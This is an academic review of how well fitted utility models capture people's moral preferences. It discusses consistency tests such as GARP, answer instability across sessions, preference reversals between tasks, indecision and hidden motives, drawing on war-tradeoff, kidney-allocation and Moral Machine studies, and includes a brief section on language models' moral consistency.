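An assignment is clear when each person's probability of belonging to a given type is close to 0 or 1. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) proposes the same check for a model with two types, both of which care somewhat about acting as they would want everyone to act. The check is weak on its own because, with enough answers per person, almost everyone will fit one class better than the others, even if people are spread evenly along a continuum. Types can also differ in more than taste. In that study, one type's choices were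 about twice as sensitive to differences in utility as the other's.

Stability over time is better evidence, because classes that came from chance patterns in one set of answers would probably not reappear. But a stable class could still consist of people who always answer carefully or always use the same shortcut.

Predicting behaviour in a different task is harder still. Bruhin and colleagues' students also decided whether to repay another player's trust, and whether to reward or punish someone for an earlier action. The three types, with a total of 12 preference parameters, predicted individual behaviour almost as well as separate estimates for 160 people, which needed 640. As expected, the strongly altruistic students gave the largest rewards, and those who disliked being behind were the most willing to punish unfairness. But the students who disliked being behind also repaid trust when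 it cost them fairly little, although their fitted preferences implied that they never would. The types therefore helped predict behaviour in new situations, but they did not fully describe what those students cared about.

Researchers also need to know people's reasons before they can interpret a class as a moral view. One commuter might oppose a higher car tax because it would hurt poorer drivers most, and another because they would rather keep the €300. The two could answer all 16 questions identically and belong to the same class for years. Researchers could ask respondents to explain their answers, have someone who doesn't know which class each person is in sort the explanations, and check whether people in the same class gave similar reasons.

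## What tests of consistency add to a good fit

To fit a utility model, a modeller starts with a formula and measures how closely its predictions match people's choices. Economists can also test, without a formula, whether a person's choices contradict one another, and so whether any sensible utility function could have produced them.

### Two crossing sets of options

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this test to judgments about a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B and has to decide how. If it fights only on the battlefield, soldiers on both sides will die. If it bombs B's cities, civilians will die instead, and B will surrender sooner. It can also combine the two. The table shows the options in two of the study's scenarios, restated as millions of lives saved.

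| | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) |
|---|---|
| First scenario | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| Second scenario | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose someone picks (0, 6) in the first scenario and (1, 3) in the second. In the first, they passed over (1, 4), so they must find (0, 6) at least as right. But (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves a million more soldiers and the same number of civilians, so they must find (0, 6) more right than (1, 3). In the second scenario, they passed over (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6), so they must also find (1, 3) more right than (0, 6), which is a contradiction. This person sacrifices every civilian when each death saves two soldiers, but spares some when each death saves three and a half.

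On a graph, each scenario's options lie roughly along a line, and the two lines cross. The choices contradict each other because each lies below the other scenario's line, which means the other scenario offered something better. If one line lay entirely above the other, no two choices could contradict each other this way.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. If a choice, or a chain of choices, shows that a person finds *x* at least as right as *y*, no choice may show that they find *y* strictly better than *x*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from a simpler axiom that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to the practical tests that Hal Varian set out in 1982.

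The central result, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, is that a finite set of choices from options like these satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced all of them. A well-behaved function is continuous, increases with the number of lives saved, and rises by no more with each additional life than with the one before. The test needs some assumption of this kind, because a person who was indifferent between all outcomes could choose anything without contradiction.

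The theorem shows that a suitable function exists but not which one it is, so a person can pass the test even if the usual model fits their choices badly. In the war scenarios, a weighted sum of civilians and soldiers favours an extreme option, because if one exchange of civilians for soldiers is worth making, so is the next. Someone who always compromises may satisfy GARP perfectly, but no weighted sum would predict their choices well. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than GARP, since it also requires the probabilities of different choices to follow from a single set of scores.

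### Twenty-one ways to end a war

Guzmán and colleagues had 1,745 adults in the United States judge 21 scenarios, each with two to seven options. Sacrificing one civilian saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Participants chose what they felt was morally right, even if it differed from what they thought was right. In the basic story, B's civilians had opposed the war and both armies had drafted their soldiers. Each participant also judged the same 21 scenarios with one change to the story: either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

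The scenarios cross so often that a person could commit up to 152 violations of GARP. The researchers compared participants with several kinds of simulated decision-makers. The table gives the results for the basic story.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random choice | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
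| Response to incentives plus chance | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent choice with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Extreme choice with compromises as slips | 39% | 62% | 3 |

In the two changed stories, 77 and 78 per cent of participants had no violations.

The simulated deciders in the fourth row show most clearly what the test adds to a good fit. The researchers drew each of a decider's 21 answers from those that participants had given to the same scenario. These deciders save more soldiers when the exchange improves, just as participants do on average, so a pooled model would fit both groups about equally well. But the typical simulated decider violated GARP 45 times and the typical participant never did, a difference in individual consistency that the averages could not show.

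A decider assembled from many people's answers doesn't reflect any one person's view. Being more consistent than such a decider shows that participants answered in some steady way, though not necessarily by maximising a utility function.

A person who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, cannot violate GARP in this study, and 367 people gave the same extreme answer all 42 times. Someone who refuses on principle to trade civilians for soldiers therefore passes the test, as does someone who weighs the two and always reaches the same result.

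The more informative cases are the 71 per cent of participants who compromised in at least one of their two stories. When compromises were available, they chose one 58 per cent of the time, which counts against a simple weighted sum. Most of them also had no violations, which supports the existence of some utility function for each of those participants.

### What the dispute with Greene settles

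Guzmán and colleagues argue that participants' consistency reveals a "moral trade-off system" in the mind. One part constructs a function that assigns each outcome a degree of rightness, another works out which outcomes are available, and a third finds the best of these. They think people are conscious only of the resulting judgment.

They present their findings as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes a slow, effortful process that typically favours the option with the best consequences and a fast, emotional one that typically opposes it. In 2012, Cushman and Greene suggested that the emotional process might produce demands that people cannot weigh against anything else, and called for a test of this idea. If they were right, people in the war study should have chosen extremes.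 Most participants compromised at least once, and 85 per cent of those who compromised in a given story did so three times or more, which is hard to explain as accidental clicks.

Greene replied in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can …* (2023) that the theory leaves room for compromises and allows people to respond to incentives, and cited earlier work on how the mind combines emotional aversion with an assessment of consequences. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that the theory must also explain why people's compromises satisfy GARP. Responding to incentives does not guarantee this, as the simulated deciders with 45 violations show.

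However, those deciders responded to incentives erratically, because each of their answers could come from a different person. Someone who responds steadily to incentives can satisfy GARP without searching for the best outcome. Suppose the share of soldiers they save depends only on how many soldiers each civilian's death saves, and never falls as that number rises. Then their choices, before rounding to whole millions, cannot violate GARP.

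An even simpler rule passes on the actual options, although Guzmán and colleagues write that "no inflexible rule can produce GARP-respecting compromises". Someone who always picks the middle option commits no violations in any of the 21 scenarios, provided that when there are two middle options, or only two options in all, they pick the one that saves more soldiers. They choose as if they were maximising the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, with a small bonus for soldiers to break ties. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some such function fits any consistent set of choices, but the person need not have used it.

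This also weakens the argument against conscious reasoning. Guzmán and colleagues calculate that someone deliberately avoiding contradictions would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes, but a person who follows a fixed rule doesn't need to remember any of them.

Few participants can have followed the middle rule exactly, because on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them. But the example shows that the test cannot distinguish maximising from other consistent ways of choosing. The study gives good evidence against the idea that most people refuse to harm civilians whatever the benefit. It doesn't show that the mind contains the three proposed parts, or that emotion and reasoning don't settle the balance between them. Cosmides and colleagues are right that the dual-process theory needs an account of how that balance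 comes about before anyone can test it on this point.

An experiment could distinguish between some of these possibilities by removing an extreme option that a participant had not chosen. Someone who maximises a fixed function would keep the same choice, since it is still the best available, while someone who picks the middle option would often switch.

### Telling inconsistency from noise

The war study counted violations in single answers. In surveys that show two options at a time, a violation of GARP is a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But a person with a consistent ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by mistake. If they follow their ranking 80 per cent of the time in each pair, and their mistakes are independent, they will produce a cycle in 16 per cent of attempts at these three pairs.

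Researchers therefore need repeated choices and an account of the noise. Regenwetter and colleagues, in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested 28 people's moral judgments against three such accounts:

- Each person has one ranking and follows it at least half the time in every pair.
- Each person has one ranking and almost never departs from it.
- Each person moves between several rankings, all of them free of cycles.

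A person's choices can fit the first account but not the third, or the reverse. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C only 60 per cent of the time. One noisy ranking could explain this, but no mixture of rankings could. In any mixture, the sum of the first two percentages minus the third is at most 100, and here it is 120. Now suppose someone uses a mixture of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each equally often. They choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which no single noisy ranking can explain.

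All 28 people's choices were consistent with both the first and third accounts. The second account did poorly. A statistical comparison of the models favoured the third, in which people's preferences themselves are uncertain. So the test gave no evidence of incoherent moral preferences in this group, but it also didn't show that each person had a single stable ranking. If people do move between rankings, one fitted utility function averages over a person's different judgments, much as a pooled model averages over different people.

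Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee that the underlying preferences are free of cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to look for cycles that noise cannot explain. Noise is most likely to change choices between nearly equal options, and people make those choices slowly. A cycle caused by noise should therefore include at least one slow choice.

The researchers reanalysed two experiments in which participants chose repeatedly between gambles. Participants' majority choices broke transitivity in about 21 per cent of the possible cycles in one experiment and 15 per cent in the other. In 54 and 90 per cent of those cases respectively, every choice in the cycle was faster than the participant's median. The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on the response-time theorem for finding which option is better on average. A substantial share of the violations remained,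 and no model that combines transitive preferences with noise can account for them.

In a typical cycle, participants repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to their original gamble. The kidney-study participant who considered dependents only when years of life were similar could produce cycles in the same way. These experiments show that such preferences exist, but we cannot infer from choices between gambles how common they are in moral judgment.

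### Language models

Researchers have given similar tests to large language models, but passing may mean less for a model than for a person. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested 39 models on five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model picked one of 100 sets of answers. A budget limited the available answers, so getting closer to the preferred answer on one question meant moving further from the preferred answer on another.

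None of the 39 models satisfied GARP strictly. Seror therefore scored each model by how far the budgets would have to shrink before its contradictions disappeared, and compared this score with those of 1,000 sets of random choices. Two models scored higher than 99 per cent of the random sets, and seven scored higher than 95 per cent. About two would have reached the 95 per cent mark by luck, so some of the seven probably did better than random choice. But one of the seven scored only 0.333, where 1 means full consistency.

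Seror notes that the limited options may have lowered the scores, and that consistent answers may only imitate patterns in the models' training text. Scores also depend on the task. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on simple tasks that involved dividing a budget between two goods.

More recent models still give unstable moral rankings. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation in 12 sets of scenarios per model. In 60 per cent of the sets, the model's more likely answers formed a ranking without contradictions. Random answers to the 21 pairs would do so only about one time in 400. But reversing the order of the two violations in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

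Averaging hid this problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would have attributed to each model a ranking it never produced.

### One story at a time

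People's answers can depend on the story too. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to participants' average answers in each version of the war. With *c* for civilians spared and *s* for soldiers saved, it is

$$v(c,s) = \alpha^{1/\sigma}\, c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\, s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} .$$

*α* is the weight on civilians, and *σ* controls how strongly the choice responds when each civilian's death saves more soldiers. Unlike a weighted sum, this function can favour compromises, because each further life of one kind adds less than the one before. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted values.

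| Story | *α* | *σ* | Share of soldiers saved when each civilian's death saves two | Soldiers worth one civilian when equal numbers survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 67% | 0.98 |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 1.99 | 56% | 1.25 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 32% | 2.09 |

The function fits the averages extremely closely, but an average can look like a compromise even when it combines people who always spare the civilians with people who always save the soldiers. The weight of 0.61 may therefore not describe anyone. The weight also depends on the story. Had researchers run only the version with volunteer soldiers, they would have concluded that a civilian's life counts for about twice as much as a soldier's, rather than about the same, as in the version where civilians supported the war.

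Individually, 78 per cent of participants also gave different judgments in their two stories. About half of these people had no violations in either story. A utility function can therefore fit their judgments in each story, but no single function based only on the number of survivors can fit both.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary function for each situation and discards it afterwards. A permanent function that also took account of who was willing to fight would produce the same answers, so the choices don't show which kind the mind uses. The change in answers between stories also doesn't suggest that participants lacked settled moral views. People can reasonably think that those who chose a war should bear more of its harm, and 69 per cent of participants never gave an answer that went against this idea when the story changed.

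*Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can reverse completely when researchers elicit them with a different task. A GARP test within one task would not detect such a reversal, because the answers to each task could be consistent on their own. If a person's answers pass the test, we can represent them with a utility function for that task and story, but we would need new choices to know whether the same function fits other tasks or stories.

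We would also need to ask people whether they endorse the balance the function describes. If someone always picked the middle option, the fitted weight on civilians would be about 0.5, whether they believed that civilians and soldiers matter equally or only wanted to avoid an extreme answer.

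## Whether the choices express stable and complete judgments

A person's answers can pass every consistency test in one sitting and still be different a week later. The person may also have had no view about the two patients, or had one and hidden it. Szép (2022) points out in *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models* that standard choice models allow for none of this, because they assume that people can compare any two options, don't change their minds, and reveal their preferences through their choices.

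### The same patients on different days

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people repeat their answers. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the second study, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session, so one person could judge the same pair up to 20 times. The analysis of that study included 52 participants.

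Nearly everyone chose the same patient in three of the pairs, but people were divided on the other three. In one of those three, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. People chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

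Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a pair of patients as the share of their answers that match their more frequent choice. It averaged at least 99 per cent for the easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent for the contested ones. These figures make the answers look slightly more consistent than they were, because stability cannot fall below 50 per cent, and someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average about 59 per cent. For the contested pair above, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

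Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also answered more slowly when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice. People changed their answers to contested pairs more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

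A random utility model predicts this pattern. In the logit model, someone who picks a patient 86 per cent of the time has a utility difference of 1.8 between the two, and the random term accounts for the other 14 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues worry that close pairs, which reveal the most about a person's weights, get the least stable answers. But under the logit model the two go together, because the information in an answer is proportional to

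$$p(1-p),$$

where *p* is the probability of choosing the first patient. This is largest when *p* is 0.5. If someone always picks the same patient, we learn only that the difference is large, whereas the rate at which they switch shows how large it is. So switching alone is no evidence against a stable utility function.

It also doesn't prevent a good fit, since many of the pairs are easy. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) predicted about 90 per cent of individual participants' held-out choices in survey data from the same research project, about the same share as Cousins and colleagues did.

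### Have the weights changed?

If the weights themselves changed from one session to the next, that would be a more serious problem. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two logistic models of the same person made the same prediction for 83 to 85 per cent of pairs.

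Sixty answers don't determine a person's weights precisely, so two sessions would give somewhat different models even if the person had not changed. Some of this seemingly considerable change may therefore be sampling error. To measure that error, the researchers ran a control in which they answered each participant's questions using a fixed rule, checking the features in strict order and without error, and fitted models to those answers in the same way. The table shows average agreement between logistic models.

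| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 79.9% | 77.7% |

In the first study, the participants' models disagreed on 15.2 per cent of pairs, and the fixed rule's models disagreed on 9.7 per cent. In the second, the figures were 17.3 and 10.7 per cent. A little over three-fifths of the apparent change would therefore have appeared even if nobody had changed anything. This estimate is rough because some rules are easier than others to learn from 60 answers.

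The models fitted to a person's separate sessions differ more than those fitted to a fixed rule's, and Boerstler and colleagues take the excess as evidence that people changed how they decided. It could also be noise. The fixed rule answers a close call the same way every time and people do not, so even a person with constant weights would produce session models that differ more than the rule's. A better control would simulate people with fixed weights and as much noise as people showed on the repeated pairs.

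The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about five percentage points more than they agreed with others. But the comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions, which contained less sampling error than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been wider.

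A larger study offers better evidence of real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed responses from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models fitted to those sessions agreed. If weights and noise had both stayed constant, the length of the gap would have made no difference. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and because it pooled all participants, it could also have arisen if people who left longer gaps were less attentive.

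About half of the participants relied more on their most important features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have been getting tired, or may have been working out what they thought. The choices look the same either way, but we should trust the early answers more in the first case and the late ones more in the second.

The least stable participants appeared to use the most features. They might have been weighing more considerations, but random answers would also produce this pattern, because a model fitted to random answers gives every feature a little weight by chance. A neural network trained on each person's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. An AI system that learns people's moral preferences this way would serve some of them much worse than others, even if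 its average accuracy looked good.

### When the question changes the answer

People's answers also depend on the kind of response researchers ask for. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies in which a total of 719 people judged two ways of killing one person to save others. One was direct and violent but saved many people, while the other was indirect and saved only a few.

In an earlier presentation of this research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) asked some people which was more right, killing directly to save 100 or killing indirectly to save 5. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in one missing number so that both actions were equally right. Someone who answers that the direct killing would have to save 20 people implies that it is the better action when it saves 100. People who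 chose favoured the direct killing in 60 per cent of pairs, while those who matched favoured it in 92 per cent.

The same thing happened within individuals. In two sessions about two weeks apart, 134 students favoured the direct killing in 53 per cent of pairs when choosing or rating, and in 86 per cent when matching. Random wavering cannot explain this, because about as many students would have switched in one direction as in the other, and the average would have stayed the same.

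*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports a similar shift for cancer programmes. One programme in each pair saved more patients, and the other spared them a painful symptom. People favoured the programme that saved more lives in 60 per cent of pairs when choosing or rating and in 85 per cent when matching. The researchers excluded 102 of 251 people for failing a comprehension check, so the result describes only those who passed. Lemli and Landy suggest that matching, which involves filling in a number, draws attention to quantities, whereas choosing and rating draw attention to vivid features such as pain.

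"Reversal" overstates some of these results. In one comparison, the majority favoured the direct killing in both tasks, and only the size of the majority changed. In another, the average ranking reversed. Among people who saw only one kind of killing, the indirect kind had the higher average rating for rightness, 1.32 to 0.13. People who saw both side by side rated the direct kind slightly higher, 0.59 to 0.50. The shift between the two conditions was statistically significant, but the second pair of ratings is almost a tie.

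Even a shift without a reversal matters for a utility model. A logit model fitted to the students' choices and ratings would imply that they are roughly indifferent when the direct killing saves 100 people. Most of their matching answers suggest that a much smaller number might be enough for indifference. The exchange rate between violence and lives saved therefore depends partly on the task, just as the weights in the war study changed with the story. Matching isn't necessarily the better measure, because someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify the violent act can't honestly answer with a number.

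Choices can also depend on which other options are available. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports attraction effects in ethical decisions, where adding a third option that is similar to but clearly worse than one of the first two makes people more likely to choose that better option. This contradicts Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. Differences in how people rank the options' features explain part of the variation in these effects.

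Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot. If so, a person's answers may not all come from a single utility function that a better survey could uncover. But this conclusion may not apply to every judgment. Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost never wavered on the easy pairs, and people will probably choose a patient who is better in most respects, whatever the task.

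### What a forced choice leaves out

Someone who has to choose between two patients cannot answer "their claims are equal" or "I can't decide." In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked each participant 15 questions about kidney patients. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose a coin flip. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers (30 per cent).

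A modeller might be able to do without expressions of indecision if undecided people behaved like everyone else or picked at random when forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions by counting how often each group chose the more popular patient.

| Group and treatment of coin tosses | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin allowed, coin tosses dropped | 89% |
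| Coin allowed, coin tosses split equally | 77% |
| Forced to choose | 83% |

Both assumptions failed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the undecided people would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced. So their forced answers contain some information about which way they lean, but don't show that they would rather not have chosen.

People can be undecided for several reasons, which McElfresh and colleagues turned into competing models. In the simplest, people toss a coin when the patients are too similar. If *d* is the utility difference and *λ* measures how attractive the coin is, the probability of a coin toss is

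$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{d} + e^{-d}} .$$

With *λ* set to 1, a person tosses the coin 58 per cent of the time when the patients are tied and 27 per cent of the time when they are 2 units apart. In another model, people are undecided unless one patient is better on every feature. They might then toss a coin because one patient has one more child, even though the other is far ahead overall. In other models, people toss a coin when both patients seem deserving or when neither does. A forced choice of A is compatible with all of these models.

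In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that people chose to flip a coin at similar rates across 14 pairs. Nine of those pairs differed in only one feature, so conflict between features cannot explain the coin tosses in them. Some people may have thought that the one difference, such as the number of dependents, shouldn't count.

Allowing indecision also made people harder to predict. In a larger dataset from McElfresh and colleagues, a decision tree predicted 78 per cent of forced choices but only 64 per cent of answers when a coin toss was an option. Part of that drop comes from having three possible answers instead of two. But language models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on the same answers missed more than three-quarters of people's coin tosses, and in over 60 per cent of the cases where they predicted a coin toss, the person had made a choice.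 High accuracy on forced choices therefore doesn't mean that a model can predict when someone is undecided.

Some people may prefer a coin toss to choosing either patient because it gives both an equal chance. No utilities for the two patients can represent this preference, because the expected utility of a fair coin toss is the average of the two patients' utilities and can never be higher than both. A modeller can give the coin toss a utility of its own, as McElfresh and colleagues do, but only if the survey offers a coin toss as an option.

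### The wish to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made a similar objection to the Moral Machine. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Half had to choose whether the car should save men or women, and 87.7 per cent of them chose women. A logit model fitted to these answers would give women a utility about 2 units higher than men's. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent of them did.

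Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who ran the Moral Machine, replied that users could ignore gender and decide on other factors, because each dilemma varied at least two. If most users had done this, the estimated effect of gender would have been close to zero, and it was in fact one of the weakest of the nine effects.

They also objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. The first two mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have worded it as the car killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray used a more neutral third option that described deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

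Awad and colleagues had further evidence from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each factor after making their choices, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Users confirmed the strong preferences from the dilemmas, for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For four weak preferences, including those for women and fit people, the most common setting was the middle. The slider settings differed from the choices only on social status, where users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the slider.

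The sliders started at settings estimated from each user's choices, which may have pulled the final settings towards those choices. That possibility makes the gap between settings and choices on status more convincing, and their agreement on age less so. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but the slider users did not. We still don't know whether most people want equal treatment by age, because the answer depends on how researchers ask.

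### Choices that hide motives

People may also choose with an audience in mind. Suppose a participant disapproves of drinkers but doesn't want the researchers to know it. They might favour the lighter drinker only when that patient would also gain more years of life, so that the extra years could explain the choice. An ordinary logit model would then underestimate how much drinking matters to them.

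Szép studied a model of such behaviour, called obfuscation, using simulated people whose true preferences were known. In one version, these people considered only what their current choice would reveal. In another, they also considered that the observer had seen their earlier choices. In both versions, the analyst could recover the preferences without systematic error, but with less confidence than if nobody had been hiding their preferences.

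This is reassuring only if people hide their motives in the way the model assumes. The simulations don't show how common this is in moral surveys. Asking participants to describe their decision rules wouldn't settle the question either, since someone who disguises their choices can also disguise their explanations.

### Which problems averaging solves

The usual defence of these surveys is that noise averages out. If a person's answers vary randomly around a stable judgment, more answers give better estimates of the weights, or at least of their ratios. This is a good answer to much of what Boerstler and colleagues found. They point out that 53 per cent of choices in the contested pair described above went to the first patient, and that people's wavering makes this majority uncertain. But with up to 20 answers per person, the wavering adds very little uncertainty. The margin is uncertain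 mainly because only 52 people took part, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Averaging helps less when software has to model one person's judgments from a single session. Models from two sessions with the same person disagree on about one in six pairs of patients, so which patient the software selects could depend on the day of the survey. More sessions would reduce this problem unless the person's views are changing, in which case the average would mix earlier and later judgments and might match neither.

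More answers of the same kind don't help with the other problems. If matching and choosing give different exchange rates, a larger survey will measure each rate more precisely but won't remove the difference between them. Someone who would rather toss a coin can't say so, however many pairs they judge. And if people disguise their motives in a way the model doesn't allow for, every additional answer repeats the error. The Moral Machine's tens of millions of choices gave a very precise estimate of how much social status affected whom people saved, but researchers had to ask a different question to learn that most users would rather it had no effect.

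## When a fitted utility counts as a person's values

People with different values can make the same choices if their beliefs also differ. We could therefore still be wrong about what people value even if they gave the same answers every week, passed every consistency test and had nothing to hide, and a simple model predicted almost all of their choices.

### What a weight on "doctor" could mean

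Imagine that, in dilemmas like the Moral Machine's, people save a doctor rather than an office worker of the same age and sex 69 per cent of the time, which gives "doctor" a weight of 0.8 in the logit model. Some respondents may respect the profession. Others may not care about professions at all but expect the doctor to save other people later. Let *r* be the weight due to respect, *n* the number of people a respondent expects the doctor to save, and *b* the weight on each of those people. Then the fitted weight is

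$$w = r + b\,n .$$

The choices determine only the sum, so the 0.8 could come entirely from respect or entirely from ten expected lives weighted at 0.08 each.

To separate the two, researchers could tell respondents that the doctor has retired. The doctor would then save few or no further lives but would still be a doctor. The office worker should be retired too, so that any effect of retirement cancels out. Researchers could also compare an office worker who volunteers on a lifeboat, and is likely to save as many people as a working doctor, with an ordinary office worker. The table shows how often people would save the first person in each pair. The last column assumes that respect contributes 0.2 and expected lives 0.6.

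| Pair | Respect only | Expected lives only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or office worker | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Retired doctor or retired office worker | 69% | 50% | 55% |
| Lifeboat volunteer or office worker | 50% | 69% | 65% |

Respondents might think that a retired doctor still helps in emergencies, so researchers should also ask respondents how many people they expect each person to save. Longer descriptions might make answers noisier, which would shrink every weight, so researchers should check that other weights, such as the one on age, haven't also shrunk.

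If someone saves the doctor only for the sake of future patients, the fitted weight on "doctor" combines the value they place on lives with a belief that the doctor will save those patients, which may be false. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives a simpler case, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably mispredict what Sam eats next.

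### A summary of choices or a state of mind?

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a utility function describes, even when a person's beliefs don't complicate the question. According to revealed preference theory, to prefer A to B is just to choose A over B in certain circumstances. Beck traces the theory to Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because many economists thought it couldn't be measured. Some defenders of revealed preference theory hold that two theories are equivalent if they imply the same choices. On that view, a person who follows a strict order and a person whose weights imitate it have the same preferences, with no further difference to find.

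Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls this theory untenable. For Hausman, a preference is a mental state that ranks options by everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments. Preferences and beliefs together cause choices, so preferences can explain them. If preferences were only patterns of choice, "she chose A because she preferred it" would mean that she chose A because she chose A. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can also explain a choice by showing how it fits into a wider pattern, without naming its cause.

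Even on Hausman's account, a preference need not express a value, because a ranking can rest partly on a whim and the person may abandon it after thinking harder. A utility function could therefore capture someone's preferences exactly and still reflect prejudices they would disown.

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) also treat preferences as real mental states. They argue that we should accept that preferences exist because our best theories of choice refer to them, just as we accept that electrons exist because our best physical theories refer to them. This argument gives us less reason to treat the weights in a kidney study as real, because logistic regression, the drift-diffusion model and the two-stage rules predicted participants' choices about equally well, so none of them is clearly the best theory.

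Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples explains both choices, but either politeness or a wish for the host's approval does. Dietrich and List argue that such explanations can predict different truthful reports and different choices in new situations. For example, a guest who only wanted approval might take the large apple when nobody was looking.

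Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the view that preferences in a model are only choices. Suppose Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, before an important meeting. These choices are consistent only if the model describes the options in detail, for example as "coffee with an important meeting ahead". Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to such detailed options. A flatmate would explain the coffee by its taste and the tea by a wish to stay calm. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma therefore recommends fitting the choices first and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern.

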